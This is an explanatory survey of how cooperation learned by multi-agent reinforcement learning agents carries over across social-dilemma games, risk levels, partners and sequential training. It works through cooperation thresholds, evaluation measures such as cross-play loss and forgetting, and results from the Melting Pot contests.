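# How learned cooperation transfers across games and risk levels in multi-agent reinforcement learning

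## Games, risk and what it means for cooperation to transfer

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Agents can learn to cooperate in a given game this way, but they may not keep cooperating when something changes. Cooperation may become riskier, the game may start to reward defection, an unfamiliar agent may replace the partner, or the agents may go on to learn other tasks. Researchers use the word "transfer" for all of these cases, although they test different things.

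### Learning alongside other learners

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of an agent taking each possible action, based on what the agent observes. In most current work, a neural network computes these probabilities, so learning means changing the network's weights. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods into two families. Value-based methods, such as Q-learning, estimate the total future reward that follows each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly to increase expected reward.

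The rules of the environment stay fixed while a single agent learns, but when two agents learn together, the rules seem to change from each agent's point of view. Suppose an agent earns a good reward for hunting stag as long as its partner hunts too. If the partner's latest update makes it hunt less often, the same action in the same situation now earns the agent less, with no sign of the cause. Du and colleagues call this non-stationarity. The simplest response is independent learning, which ignores the problem. Each agent treats the others as part of the environment and keeps maximising its own reward.

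Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Price of Paranoia* that learned cooperation is fragile because every update to one agent's policy changes the mix of actions its partner faces, and the partner cannot tell a defection caused by exploration from the start of a lasting change. An agent that reacts to every exploratory defection may stop cooperating with a partner whose policy has barely changed.

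Agents often train in self-play, meaning with copies of themselves or with the same partners throughout. A high self-play score shows that these agents work well together, but not how well they would work with agents from other training runs. Researchers test that with cross-play.

### Three games from four payoffs

The simplest model of the problem has two players who each choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. If the payoffs do not depend on which player is which, four numbers describe the game. The table gives one player's payoffs.

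| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| Player defects | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call a two-player game a social dilemma when it meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection (R > P) and than cooperating alone (R > S). It must also give a higher payoff than an even chance of exploiting the partner (T) or being exploited (S), so 2R > T + S. The players must also have a motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses the two words in the same way and makes clear that they refer to differences between payoffs, not emotions.

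The order of the four payoffs decides which game the players are in. The numbers below are the matrices that Leibo and colleagues print.

| Game | Order of payoffs | R, S, T, P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 4, 0, 3, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 1 | −1 |

In a Stag Hunt, a player does best by matching the partner's action, so the only motive to defect is fear of cooperating alone. A Prisoner's Dilemma adds greed, the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Chicken has greed without fear. A player gains by defecting against a cooperator but does better to cooperate against a defector, because mutual defection is the worst outcome.

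Definitions of the Stag Hunt vary slightly. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* requires T to be greater than P. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) allows them to be equal, in which case the safe choice gives the same payoff whatever the partner does.

### The cooperation threshold

Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. Cooperating then earns pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting earns pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is at least as good when

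p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is the advantage of cooperating if the partner cooperates, weighted by the chance of that. The right side is the cost of cooperating if the partner defects, weighted likewise. In a Stag Hunt both differences are positive, and solving for p gives the lowest probability at which cooperating is a best response, the cooperation threshold:

p* = (P − S) / (R − T + P − S).

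In a Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −5, P − S is 6 and R − T is 1, so p* = 6/7, or about 0.86. A player should cooperate only if the partner will do so at least six times in seven. The Stag Hunt in the table above has the same R, T and P, but S = 0, so its threshold is only 1/2. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) uses the same R, T and P and gives S = −10 as an example, which raises the threshold to 11/12, or about 0.92.

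Changing only S is therefore a clean way to vary how risky cooperation is. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) fixes R = 2 and T = P = 1, sets S to −2, −6 and −10, and labels the results low, medium and high risk. Unlike these labels, the thresholds can be compared across papers. They are 0.75, 0.875 and about 0.92, so even the low-risk setting requires a more reliable partner than the Stag Hunt of Leibo and colleagues.

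The threshold formula has its intended meaning only in the Stag Hunt. A Prisoner's Dilemma has no threshold, because R − T is negative and P − S is positive, so the inequality fails for every p from 0 to 1. The formula then gives a number below 0 or above 1, or, with the matrix in the table, a division by zero. In Chicken it gives a valid probability, 1/2 for the matrix above, but the inequality is reversed, so a player should cooperate when the partner's probability of cooperating is *below* that value.

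The Stag Hunt has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In each, neither player gains by changing its choice alone. Mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant because it pays both players more. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is safer for a player with no idea what the other will do. If the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating pays more on average only when p* is below 1/2, so mutual cooperation is risk-dominant below that threshold and mutual defection above it. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses this rule, contradicting their own derivation.) Game theorists often use an equivalent test, comparing (R − T)² with (P − S)². In the worked example these are 1 and 36, so mutual defection is risk-dominant.

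Peysakhovich and Lerer connect this arithmetic to learning with an argument about simple learners. Each player starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag, makes the best reply to that belief, and then moves the belief towards what the partner did. If both start above p*, both hunt, both beliefs rise, and the pair settles on hunting. If both start below it, the pair settles on the safe choice. If they start on opposite sides, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. The starting points that lead to a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction. If the two beliefs were drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, both would start above p* a quarter of the time when p* is 1/2, but only about 2% of the time when it is 6/7.

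A neural network trained by reinforcement has no explicit belief about whether its partner will hunt, but Peysakhovich and Lerer argue that its learned action values play the same role. If hunting has usually been rewarded, its estimated value is high, and the network acts as if it expected its partner to hunt.

### When cooperation takes many steps

Few training environments offer a single choice between two actions. Usually an agent moves around a map, sees only part of it, and cooperates or defects through long sequences of small steps. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to apply the four payoffs to such settings. They treat cooperation as a property of whole policies, and define one set of cooperative policies and another of defecting policies. R, S, T and P are the long-run rewards agents receive when they follow policies from these sets. The environment is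 a sequential social dilemma if these rewards satisfy the four conditions above.

The payoffs have to be measured by experiment. In *Gathering*, one of their two games, players collect apples for a reward of 1 each and can fire a beam at each other. A player hit twice is removed for a while, leaving the apples to its rival, so frequent firing counts as defection. The researchers trained agents in settings with plentiful apples and short absences, which produced peaceful policies, and in settings with scarce apples and long absences, which produced aggressive ones. They then paired policies from the two groups and averaged the rewards to fill in the matrix. Most *Gathering* settings that were social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. In *Wolfpack*, where two wolves earn more for a capture when both are close to the prey, the same procedure produced all three kinds of dilemma, depending on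 the size of the group bonus and how close the wolves had to be.

So a change that seems cosmetic, such as how fast the apples grow back, can change the incentives. The experiments also distinguish choosing to cooperate from being able to. Larger networks made agents more inclined to defect in Gathering and less inclined to in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues say this is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. An agent may therefore fail to cooperate on a new map because it cannot coordinate there, even though the incentive to cooperate is unchanged.

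For larger groups, *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a suite of such environments, compares the average payoffs to cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. Fear then means that defectors do better than cooperators when there are few cooperators, and greed means that they do better when there are many.

### Shared rewards and mixed motives

Much of the research labelled "cooperation" uses tasks in which every agent receives the same reward. Du and colleagues treat these shared-reward tasks and mixed-motive games as two branches of the field with different central difficulties. When a team shares one reward, an agent can hardly tell whose action earned it. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, which is easier to learn from, but the game has many poor equilibria in which the agents can get stuck. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced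 AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for failures to cooperate, which they call miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ.

Pooling the players' rewards removes the dilemma from the Prisoner's Dilemma above and reduces the risk in the Stag Hunt. If the two players split everything evenly, each receives (S + T)/2 when one cooperates and the other defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the table, that is 2, so a player earns 3 by cooperating with a cooperator and 2 by defecting, and earns 2 by cooperating with a defector and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is now the best choice whatever the partner does. In the Stag Hunt with S = −5, each player receives −1 from a mismatch and the threshold drops from 6/7 to 2/7, which leaves some risk of miscoordination, but far less. An agent trained with pooled rewards can never gain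 from its partner's loss, so its training does not teach it to forgo such gains or to guard against a partner that takes them. It may well learn timing and division of labour, which can carry over to other games, but these skills do not determine what it will do when it could gain by defecting.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) take a stricter view in *Same Method, Different Task*, an argument about simulating societies with language models. They hold that cooperation is a problem only for agents whose interests can conflict, and that it exists as a phenomenon only where an agent could do better for itself by acting against the group. Read literally, that test would exclude the Stag Hunt, where defecting on a cooperator also lowers the defector's own reward. The Stag Hunt is better seen as a borderline case, because although players gain nothing by exploiting a cooperator, each has its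 own reward and can protect itself at the other's expense. Their own pilot study shows that a task's description can be misleading. They told 540 language-model agents that they shared a common stock, but they acknowledge that no agent's withdrawals could affect another's outcome, so the task contained no dilemma.

The choice of reward can also change which training method looks best. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, trained 16 algorithms on 20 environments, varying only how much of the partners' payoffs entered each agent's reward. They compared independent learners with methods that use information from all agents during training. The better-performing of these two classes changed in 11 of the 20 environments when partners' payoffs entered the reward. These rankings are by return, not cooperation, and some of the gaps are small. On an environment modelled on Apple's app store,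 for example, independent learners led by 8.1% under private rewards and trailed by 3.5% under a fully shared reward. Even so, a method's success on team tasks is weak evidence that it will do best when agents' interests diverge.

### Four changes that go by the name of transfer

Under any of the changes below, the agent may either act with frozen weights (zero-shot transfer) or keep learning. A frozen policy can persist in a choice that is no longer beneficial.

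When the risk level changes within the same game, only S changes. The agent keeps its weights and any expectation about its partner that they imply. Suppose it expects its partner to cooperate 70% of the time. With R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1, cooperating earns 2.8 on average when S = 0, and defecting earns 2.4. When S falls to −5, cooperating earns only 1.3 and defecting still earns 2.4, so defecting is now better even though the partner is as reliable as before. An agent that cannot observe the payoffs will at first keep cooperating because nothing it sees has changed. Its robustness should therefore be judged by how its policy changes once it starts learning from the new rewards, not by this initial cooperation.

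**A new type of game.** Raising T from 3 to 5 in the worked example turns the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Confidence in the partner is no longer a reason to cooperate, because defecting now gives a higher payoff even against a cooperator. For cooperation to transfer, the agent would have to carry over a rule for repeated play, such as conditional cooperation, which means cooperating as long as the partner does and stopping when it stops. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that letting players respond to past moves can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, this adds no better outcome because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of a single round. An agent trained only in Stag Hunts with willing partners has therefore had little reason to learn such a rule.

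When an agent meets a new partner or environment, the payoff matrix may stay the same. The agent keeps its weights, along with habits and expectations it formed around its old partners, which may be wrong for the new one. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an example from a Stag Hunt played over many steps, with R = 4, T = P = 2 and S = 0, which gives a one-round threshold of 1/2. In self-play, the less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and reached team returns near 60, while strongly risk-averse agents learned to hunt hare and reached returns near 20. When the experimenters perturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters' performance fell sharply and the hare hunters' held up, though the hare hunters had no cooperation to lose. A new environment may also change the matrix unnoticed, as it did when Leibo and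 colleagues altered the supply of apples, and a test of a new map then becomes a test of a new game as well.

**Further training on other tasks** can make an agent worse at the original game, even if the payoffs and the partner haven't changed. Unless the designers stored a copy of the policy or some of the old experience, the agent retains only what later updates left intact in its weights. This loss is known as catastrophic forgetting, and it calls for a different diagnosis from the other failures. For example, an agent that hunted stag at a threshold of 1/2 may hunt hare when it returns, even though the threshold is still 1/2 and its partner still hunts stag every time.

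## How transfer is measured

An agent that stops hunting stag may have forgotten how to, may expect a new partner not to cooperate, or may have correctly learned that hunting stag is no longer worthwhile. A single score rarely distinguishes these cases, so researchers need to measure both the agent's behavior and its reward with different partners.

### Four measures for one game

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, the share of choices that are cooperative. It shows whether behaviour has changed, but not whether the change was a mistake. For example, an agent that stops cooperating when the threshold rises above its partner's reliability has responded correctly. The rate also combines choices made in different circumstances. An agent that cooperates in half of all rounds could be choosing at random or copying its partner's last move. Computing the rate separately for rounds after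 the partner cooperated and rounds after it defected distinguishes the two.

Payoffs show what the behaviour achieved. To compare games with different payoffs, an experimenter can place an agent's average payoff U on a scale that runs from mutual defection to mutual cooperation:

normalised payoff = (U − P) / (R − P).

Normalised payoff scores mutual defection as 0 and mutual cooperation as 1. Neither endpoint depends on S, the payoff for cooperating while the other player defects, so changing only the risk level leaves the scale fixed but can still change the score. Suppose two players each cooperate 90% of the time, independently, with R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1. The same behaviour scores 0.84 when S = 0 and 0.69 when S = −5. A lower normalised payoff at higher risk is therefore not enough to show that agents cooperate less. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the score can also exceed 1. With the same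 R and P but T = 5 and S = −5, an agent that defects against a cooperator scores 1.33 and the cooperator scores −2, so experimenters should report both players' payoffs.

Cross-play loss measures how much worse agents do with partners from other training runs. Let U(i, j) be the average payoff to an agent from run i when it plays an agent from run j. Then

cross-play loss = (mean of U(i, i) over all runs) − (mean of U(i, j) over all pairs with i ≠ j).

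Suppose three training runs on the Stag Hunt with S = −5 produce two pairs of agents that hunt stag and one pair that hunts hare. The self-play mean is (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3. The cross-play mean is 0.67, because each stag hunter receives −5 when it meets a hare hunter. The loss is the difference between these means, 2.33. If all three runs had produced hare hunters, the loss would be zero, so a low loss shows that agents are compatible but doesn't show that they cooperate.

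The payoff against a partner that always defects is the last of the four measures. An agent that cooperates with such a partner at rate c earns cS + (1 − c)P on average. In a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply earns P, so the agent earns c(P − S) less per round. This measure identifies agents that cannot protect themselves, but an agent that always defects gets a perfect result, so the measure is informative only alongside the payoff with a cooperative partner.

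A single number can be very misleading, as a small example shows. Each pair plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, with R = 4, S = −5, T = 5 and P = 1. Tit-for-tat, a form of conditional cooperation, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

| Policy | Cooperation rate with a copy of itself | Normalised payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff per round against a defector |
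|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 1 | −5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Always defect | 0% | 0 | 1 |

An agent trained in Stag Hunts with willing partners could easily bring the always-cooperate policy into this game. Its cooperation rate and normalised self-play payoff would be perfect, and its cross-play loss would be zero if every training run produced the same policy. But a defecting partner would take 5 from it in every round and leave it with −5. Only the test against a defector distinguishes this agent from one that plays tit-for-tat.

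### Melting Pot's test with unfamiliar partners

Measuring transfer in games with maps and many players requires a more elaborate procedure. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced a suite of environments for this purpose in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They call an environment's map, rules and rewards the substrate, the agents under test the focal population, and the unfamiliar agents they meet the background population. A test scenario combines a substrate with a background population.

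1. A learning algorithm trains agents on a substrate, with no limit on how it uses that access. In the original experiments, a substrate for N players produced N agents, which trained together for a billion steps and became the focal population.
2. The designers separately build the background population, mostly by training bots to pursue particular events and chaining the resulting behaviours with simple code. In *Clean Up*, where players must neglect their harvest to keep a river clean, one bot cleans only while others are cleaning. Focal agents never train with these bots.
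3. The evaluators fill some places in the game with focal agents, drawing each one independently, and the rest with bots. Nobody learns during the test.
4. They average the returns of the m focal players and leave the bots out. The score is (1/m) × (sum of the focal players' expected returns), which the researchers call the focal per-capita return.
5. They rescale this return so that the worst agent tested scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on that test scenario.

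In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether they still cooperate when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, bots are the majority, and the focal agents have to adapt to unfamiliar conventions. A third mode fills every place with copies of one focal agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way. This mode reveals when agents rely on a fixed division of labour. On one chemistry-themed substrate, an algorithm called OPRE did well in self-play but badly when copies of a single agent had to do every job.

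The scenarios thus vary the partners' behaviour and the number of strangers but keep the game fixed. The suite contains both a Stag Hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Leibo and colleagues train separate agents for each, and they note that a policy trained on one substrate cannot be used on another because the observations and actions may differ. A high score is therefore evidence of how well agents do with new partners, but not that their cooperation would survive a higher risk level or a new temptation to defect.

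The first experiments compared three algorithms, each in a selfish version, which maximised its own reward, and a prosocial version, which shared rewards with the other players during training. In the Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial versions matched the selfish ones in self-play but scored closer to random with unfamiliar partners. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. The gap was wider in *Commons Harvest: Open*, where apples stop growing back once players strip a patch bare. Agents that held back did well when they all did so, but otherwise they left more apples for others to take. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* reports raw scores of 51.2 in self-play and 5.5 in one test scenario for the prosocial version of A3C, a standard algorithm, compared with 16.1 and 16.7 for the selfish version.

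That result did not hold everywhere, even at the time. In *Clean Up*, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. A year later, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and repeated the comparison with revised algorithms. Prosocial agents still did worse overall, but they did best on several substrates, including the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The weakness of prosocial training against strangers therefore seems to depend on the algorithm and the set of scenarios.

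Agapiou and colleagues also show how the rescaling in the fifth step can go wrong. In *Coins*, mutual defection usually produces returns near zero and mutual cooperation produces large positive ones, but a random agent does terribly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the random agent scores −100, a defecting agent 0, and the best agent tested 5. The defecting agent's normalised score is then 0.95. For this reason, every algorithm looked strong on *Coins*, although none had learned to cooperate. The matrix-game formula avoids the problem because R and P are part of the game's definition, whereas Melting Pot's endpoints depend on which agents the researchers tested.

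### What the contests rewarded

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2023 contest that opened Melting Pot to outside teams. It covers four substrates, one of them a Prisoner's Dilemma, and 51 held-out scenarios. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists the practice scenarios for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which give a good idea of the partners involved. These include bots that always cooperate, bots that always defect, and bots that cooperate until a player has defected on them a set number of times and then retaliate for good. To do well with all of them, an agent must be able to sustain cooperation without letting defectors exploit it.

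Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best earlier baseline. The winning entry used no learning, only rules that its designers had written by hand for each substrate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rules made an agent collect one colour of resource where it could and then interact with the nearest player, regardless of what that player had done before. Of the eight entries that the organisers profiled in detail, the winner did worst on the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its results on the other substrates made up for this because the ranking averaged over all four.

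Trivedi and colleagues also compared focal agents' returns with the bots' and found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low ones. In one recorded episode on *Territory: Rooms*, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and then shared its territory, which is a success when measured by focal per-capita return. The organisers concluded that future contests should rank entries separately for each substrate, use several measures of welfare and vary the scenarios more. The test was also only partly unseen, because a practice round had given teams feedback on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and let them revise their agents.

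*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later reanalysed the scores to estimate which abilities they reflected. It used labels that mark what each scenario demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, a statistical model estimated one ability per demand, plus a base rate of success where a demand is absent. Higher-scoring entries had markedly higher base rates, and some lower-scoring entries appeared better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. The estimates are rough because some labels apply to few scenarios and the analysis kept only seven of the original sixteen labels. The model also ignores differences between substrates, so skill on one map could be mistaken for a high base rate.

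The successor contest, held in 2024, switched to agents built on language models and situations described in text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings, including haggling over prices, a strike, and a reality show whose contestants play Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunts. All entries used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The 25 teams supplied only the code around it, which handled tasks such as memory and calculation, so the contest compared agent designs rather than policies learned by reinforcement.

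Smith and colleagues normalised scores between the theoretical minimum and maximum of each scenario, which avoids the trouble with *Coins*. The average score was 0.426, and only five agents did significantly better than a baseline "rational agent". Persuasion, negotiation and following conventions each lowered expected scores by ten to twenty percentage points when a scenario called for them. The 14 held-out scenarios changed the partners, the number of players, and the time and place of the story, but all five settings had appeared during development. Even so, several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the development scenarios, a sign of overfitting to familiar partners and stories.

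### Scoring agents that go on learning

The contests froze agents before testing them. When agents train on several games in sequence, experimenters need to test every game after each stage of training. Let a(i, j) be the score on game i after training has reached game j, with N games in all, and let b(i) be an untrained agent's score on game i. Four summaries are in common use:

- average performance = (1/N) × sum over all i of a(i, N)
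- forgetting = (1/(N − 1)) × sum over i < N of max(0, a(i, i) − a(i, N))
- backward transfer = (1/(N − 1)) × sum over i < N of [a(i, N) − a(i, i)]
- forward transfer = (1/(N − 1)) × sum over i > 1 of [a(i, i − 1) − b(i)]

Forgetting and backward transfer both compare an agent's score on a game just after training on it with its score on that game after training on all the games, but only backward transfer counts improvements as well as losses. Forward transfer compares an agent's score on a game it has not yet trained on with an untrained agent's score.

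The following scores are invented. Each represents an agent's normalised payoff when it plays copies of itself. The agent trains on a low-risk Stag Hunt, then a high-risk Stag Hunt, then a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Score on | Untrained | After low-risk Stag Hunt | After high-risk Stag Hunt | After Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk Stag Hunt | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| High-risk Stag Hunt | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
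| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Average performance is (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.23. Scores fell by 0.5 on the low-risk Stag Hunt and 0.7 on the high-risk one, so forgetting is 0.6 and backward transfer is −0.6. If the experiment had stopped after two games, forgetting would have been 0 and backward transfer +0.1, because training on the high-risk game improved the score on the low-risk one. Forward transfer is the mean of 0.5 − 0.0 and 0.7 − 0.1, which is 0.55.

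Before training on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent already cooperated in it, at 0.7. Training on that game then lowered the score to 0.2, as the agent and its copies learned to defect. None of the summaries isolates this drop. Forward transfer uses only the 0.7, so on that measure alone the sequence looks like a success. Average performance includes only the 0.2, and the other two summaries leave out the last game. Missing the change in score does little harm on most tasks, because training on a task usually improves the score on it. In a social dilemma, it can hide what the experiment was meant to detect, so researchers should publish the whole matrix.

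Published definitions differ in ways that matter for social dilemmas. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long sequences of shared-reward tasks, mostly cooking in changing kitchens, divides each drop in score by the score the agent had reached and gives more weight to drops that come early. This works for counts of soup delivered, but not for a normalised payoff that scores mutual defection as 0, because the division fails if the agents had learned only to defect. *MEAL* bases forward transfer on speed of learning instead of the score when the agent first meets a task. The formula is (L − B)/(1 − B), where L is the agent's average score while training on a task and B is the same average for an agent trained only on that task. A score of 1 is the best that one agent could do by itself, and good teams exceed it. If B went above 1, the formula would turn an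 advantage into a negative number.

Tomilin and colleagues point out that two agents can deliver as much soup when one does all the work as when they share it, so the score can stay steady even if cooperation declines. The choice of partner also affects the matrix. When an agent plays with copies of itself, a small loss of skill in each copy can add up to a failure of the pair. Testing the agent with a fixed partner shows how much skill the agent itself has lost.

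### Controls for a claim about a new game

To show that cooperation has transferred from one game to another, an experimenter has to rule out other explanations for a high score. The most basic comparison is with an untrained agent, which can score surprisingly well. In *Commons Harvest: Open*, groups of random agents earned 30.0 each, nearly double the 16.1 of trained selfish agents, because they stripped the apple patches less efficiently. In one cooking scenario of *Melting Pot 2.0*, the random agent outscored every trained agent by staying out of the bots' way. A transferred agent that outscores a selfish agent in such settings may be less competent rather than more cooperative.

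The experimenter also needs a baseline agent trained directly on the target game, with the same algorithm and at least as much training. Without this baseline, a score of 0.5 could mean either that half the cooperation failed to transfer or that the target game is hard for any agent. Melting Pot's exploiters were meant to provide the baseline, but they were inadequate in *Clean Up* and *Commons Harvest: Open* because they were selfish learners in games that require cooperation. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters which share rewards within their group might give a better upper bound. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, directly trained agents may well settle on mutual defection. A more useful test is then whether earlier training on another game leads to a better outcome after the same number of further training steps.

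A Stag Hunt experiment needs several training runs with different random seeds, because each run tends to end in one equilibrium or the other. If a method reaches stag hunting in half of its runs, there is a one-in-eight chance that three runs will all succeed and make it look perfectly reliable. Averages can also mislead, since a cooperation rate of 60% over five runs may mean that three always cooperate and two never do. The original Melting Pot experiments trained each algorithm once per substrate, and *Melting Pot 2.0* used three runs. Longer tests cannot make up for few training runs. The 2023 contest played 80 episodes of each final scenario, which gives a precise estimate of how well a submitted agent performs but does not show whether the same training would produce a similar agent again.

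Finally, the experimenter should check whether the agent responds to payoffs at all. One way is to change only the rewards, keeping the partner and everything the agent sees the same. The most informative version changes them so that the previously cooperative action lowers both players' payoffs. If the agent keeps choosing that action after experiencing the new rewards, it is acting out of habit, and its cooperation in other games is weaker evidence of transfer.

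Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, used a related check. They compared a model's choices in one-off and repeated versions of the same story, since repetition can make cooperation rational. They also had crowdworkers and a language model write stories with the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma and judge whether stories fitted, and these judges accepted up to 85% of the unsuitable stories. Maps and grid games also need checking for the intended incentives, using the kind of payoff measurement described earlier for *Gathering*.

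## What higher risk does to a learned cooperative policy

The Stag Hunt in the gifting experiments has R = 2, T = P = 1 and three risk levels. Suppose two agents have each learned to cooperate 80% of the time. Hunting hare always gives a reward of 1, so hunting stag makes sense only if its average reward is more than 1.

| | S = −2 | S = −6 | S = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation threshold | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.917 |
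| Average payoff from cooperating with an 80% cooperator | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Share of defections at which cooperating breaks even | 25% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

These agents have a reason to cooperate only at the lowest risk level. If they keep learning in small steps, they move towards full cooperation there and towards mutual defection at the two higher levels.

Two agents that always cooperate each earn 2 and would earn 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium whether S is −2 or −1,000. Neither agent ever hunts alone, so neither ever receives S. Higher risk therefore doesn't affect their cooperation until one of them defects, but it reduces the number of defections that cooperation can withstand.

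### Where the first defections come from

Learning agents have to explore, so even a committed cooperator sometimes defects. Under a common scheme, an agent picks a random action in a fixed share of rounds. If that share is 20% and there are two actions, a cooperator defects in 10% of rounds. Its partner still earns more by cooperating when S is −2 or −6, but not when S is −10. So the same training settings can sustain cooperation at one risk level but undermine it at a higher one.

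Averages understate the problem, because agents learn from individual rounds. A value-based learner might value stag at 2 and hare at 1, and move its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. When S = −10, a single defection by the partner lowers the learner's estimate for stag from 2 to 0.8, and the learner switches to hare. The switch takes two defections in a row at S = −6 and three at S = −2. After switching, the learner hunts stag only when it explores, so it rarely finds out that its partner would have cooperated. The partner receives S whenever it hunts stag alone, and soon switches too.

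A smaller learning rate would make the agent react less to each outcome, but the agent would also need more evidence to learn which action is better. With a partner who cooperates 95% of the time, cooperating is the better choice at all three risk levels, by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 per round as risk rises. This advantage shrinks while the gap between a good and a bad outcome widens from 4 to 12, so an agent would need about 36 times as many rounds at S = −10 as at S = −2 to detect the advantage with the same confidence.

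A new partner can cause the same problem even without exploration. A partner that cooperates 85% of the time is reliable enough for the low-risk game but not for the other two.

### The argument for collapse near the threshold

Ganguly and colleagues explain this fragility theoretically. In their Stag Hunt, the safe action pays a fixed amount, so T = P and the threshold is (P − S)/(R − S). If the partner cooperates with probability q, the reward for hunting stag has variance q(1 − q)(R − S)². As q approaches the threshold, the average advantage of stag over hare shrinks to zero but the variance does not. Near the threshold, chance therefore influences the agent's updates more than the difference in average reward does.

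Their next step is a claim of exponential collapse. An agent's probability of cooperating starts slightly above the threshold, by an amount ε, and its partner explores at rate δ. The agent's probability then follows

p(t) ≈ p* + ε e^(−λδt),

where λ is the learning rate multiplied by p*. Once the probability drops below p*, they argue, learning always pushes it further down, and the agent ends up hunting hare for good.

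The formula does not establish this. The expression on the right stays above p* however long the agent trains, so it would still take a run of bad luck to push the agent below p*. The direction of learning also depends on the partner's probability of cooperating, not the agent's own. If the partner still cooperates more often than p*, learning will on average raise the probability that a faltering agent cooperates. Collapse becomes self-reinforcing once both agents are below p*, as in self-play between identical copies. Cooperation is fragile near p*, but the exponential rate and the claim that one agent's lapse is irreversible are much less well supported.

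### Why caution can make cooperation harder

An agent with an unreliable partner may naturally come to value steady rewards. Ganguly and colleagues consider an agent that scores each action by its average reward minus β times the standard deviation, which approximates entropic value-at-risk, a risk measure from finance. In the game above, with S = −2 and a partner who cooperates 80% of the time, hunting stag yields an average reward of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1.6. Any β above 0.125 reduces the score for stag below 1, so the agent stops cooperating even though the partner is reliable enough for stag to have the higher average reward.

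The penalty falls on cooperation because hunting hare gives the same reward whatever the partner does. Cooperation would still be penalized more if T exceeded P. R − S is larger than T − P in every Stag Hunt, so the partner's choice affects a cooperator's reward more than a defector's. Ganguly and colleagues say the threshold rises by β√(p*(1 − p*))/(R − S). Their own definitions give β√(p*(1 − p*)), so the effect should be larger than they calculate in most of their examples.

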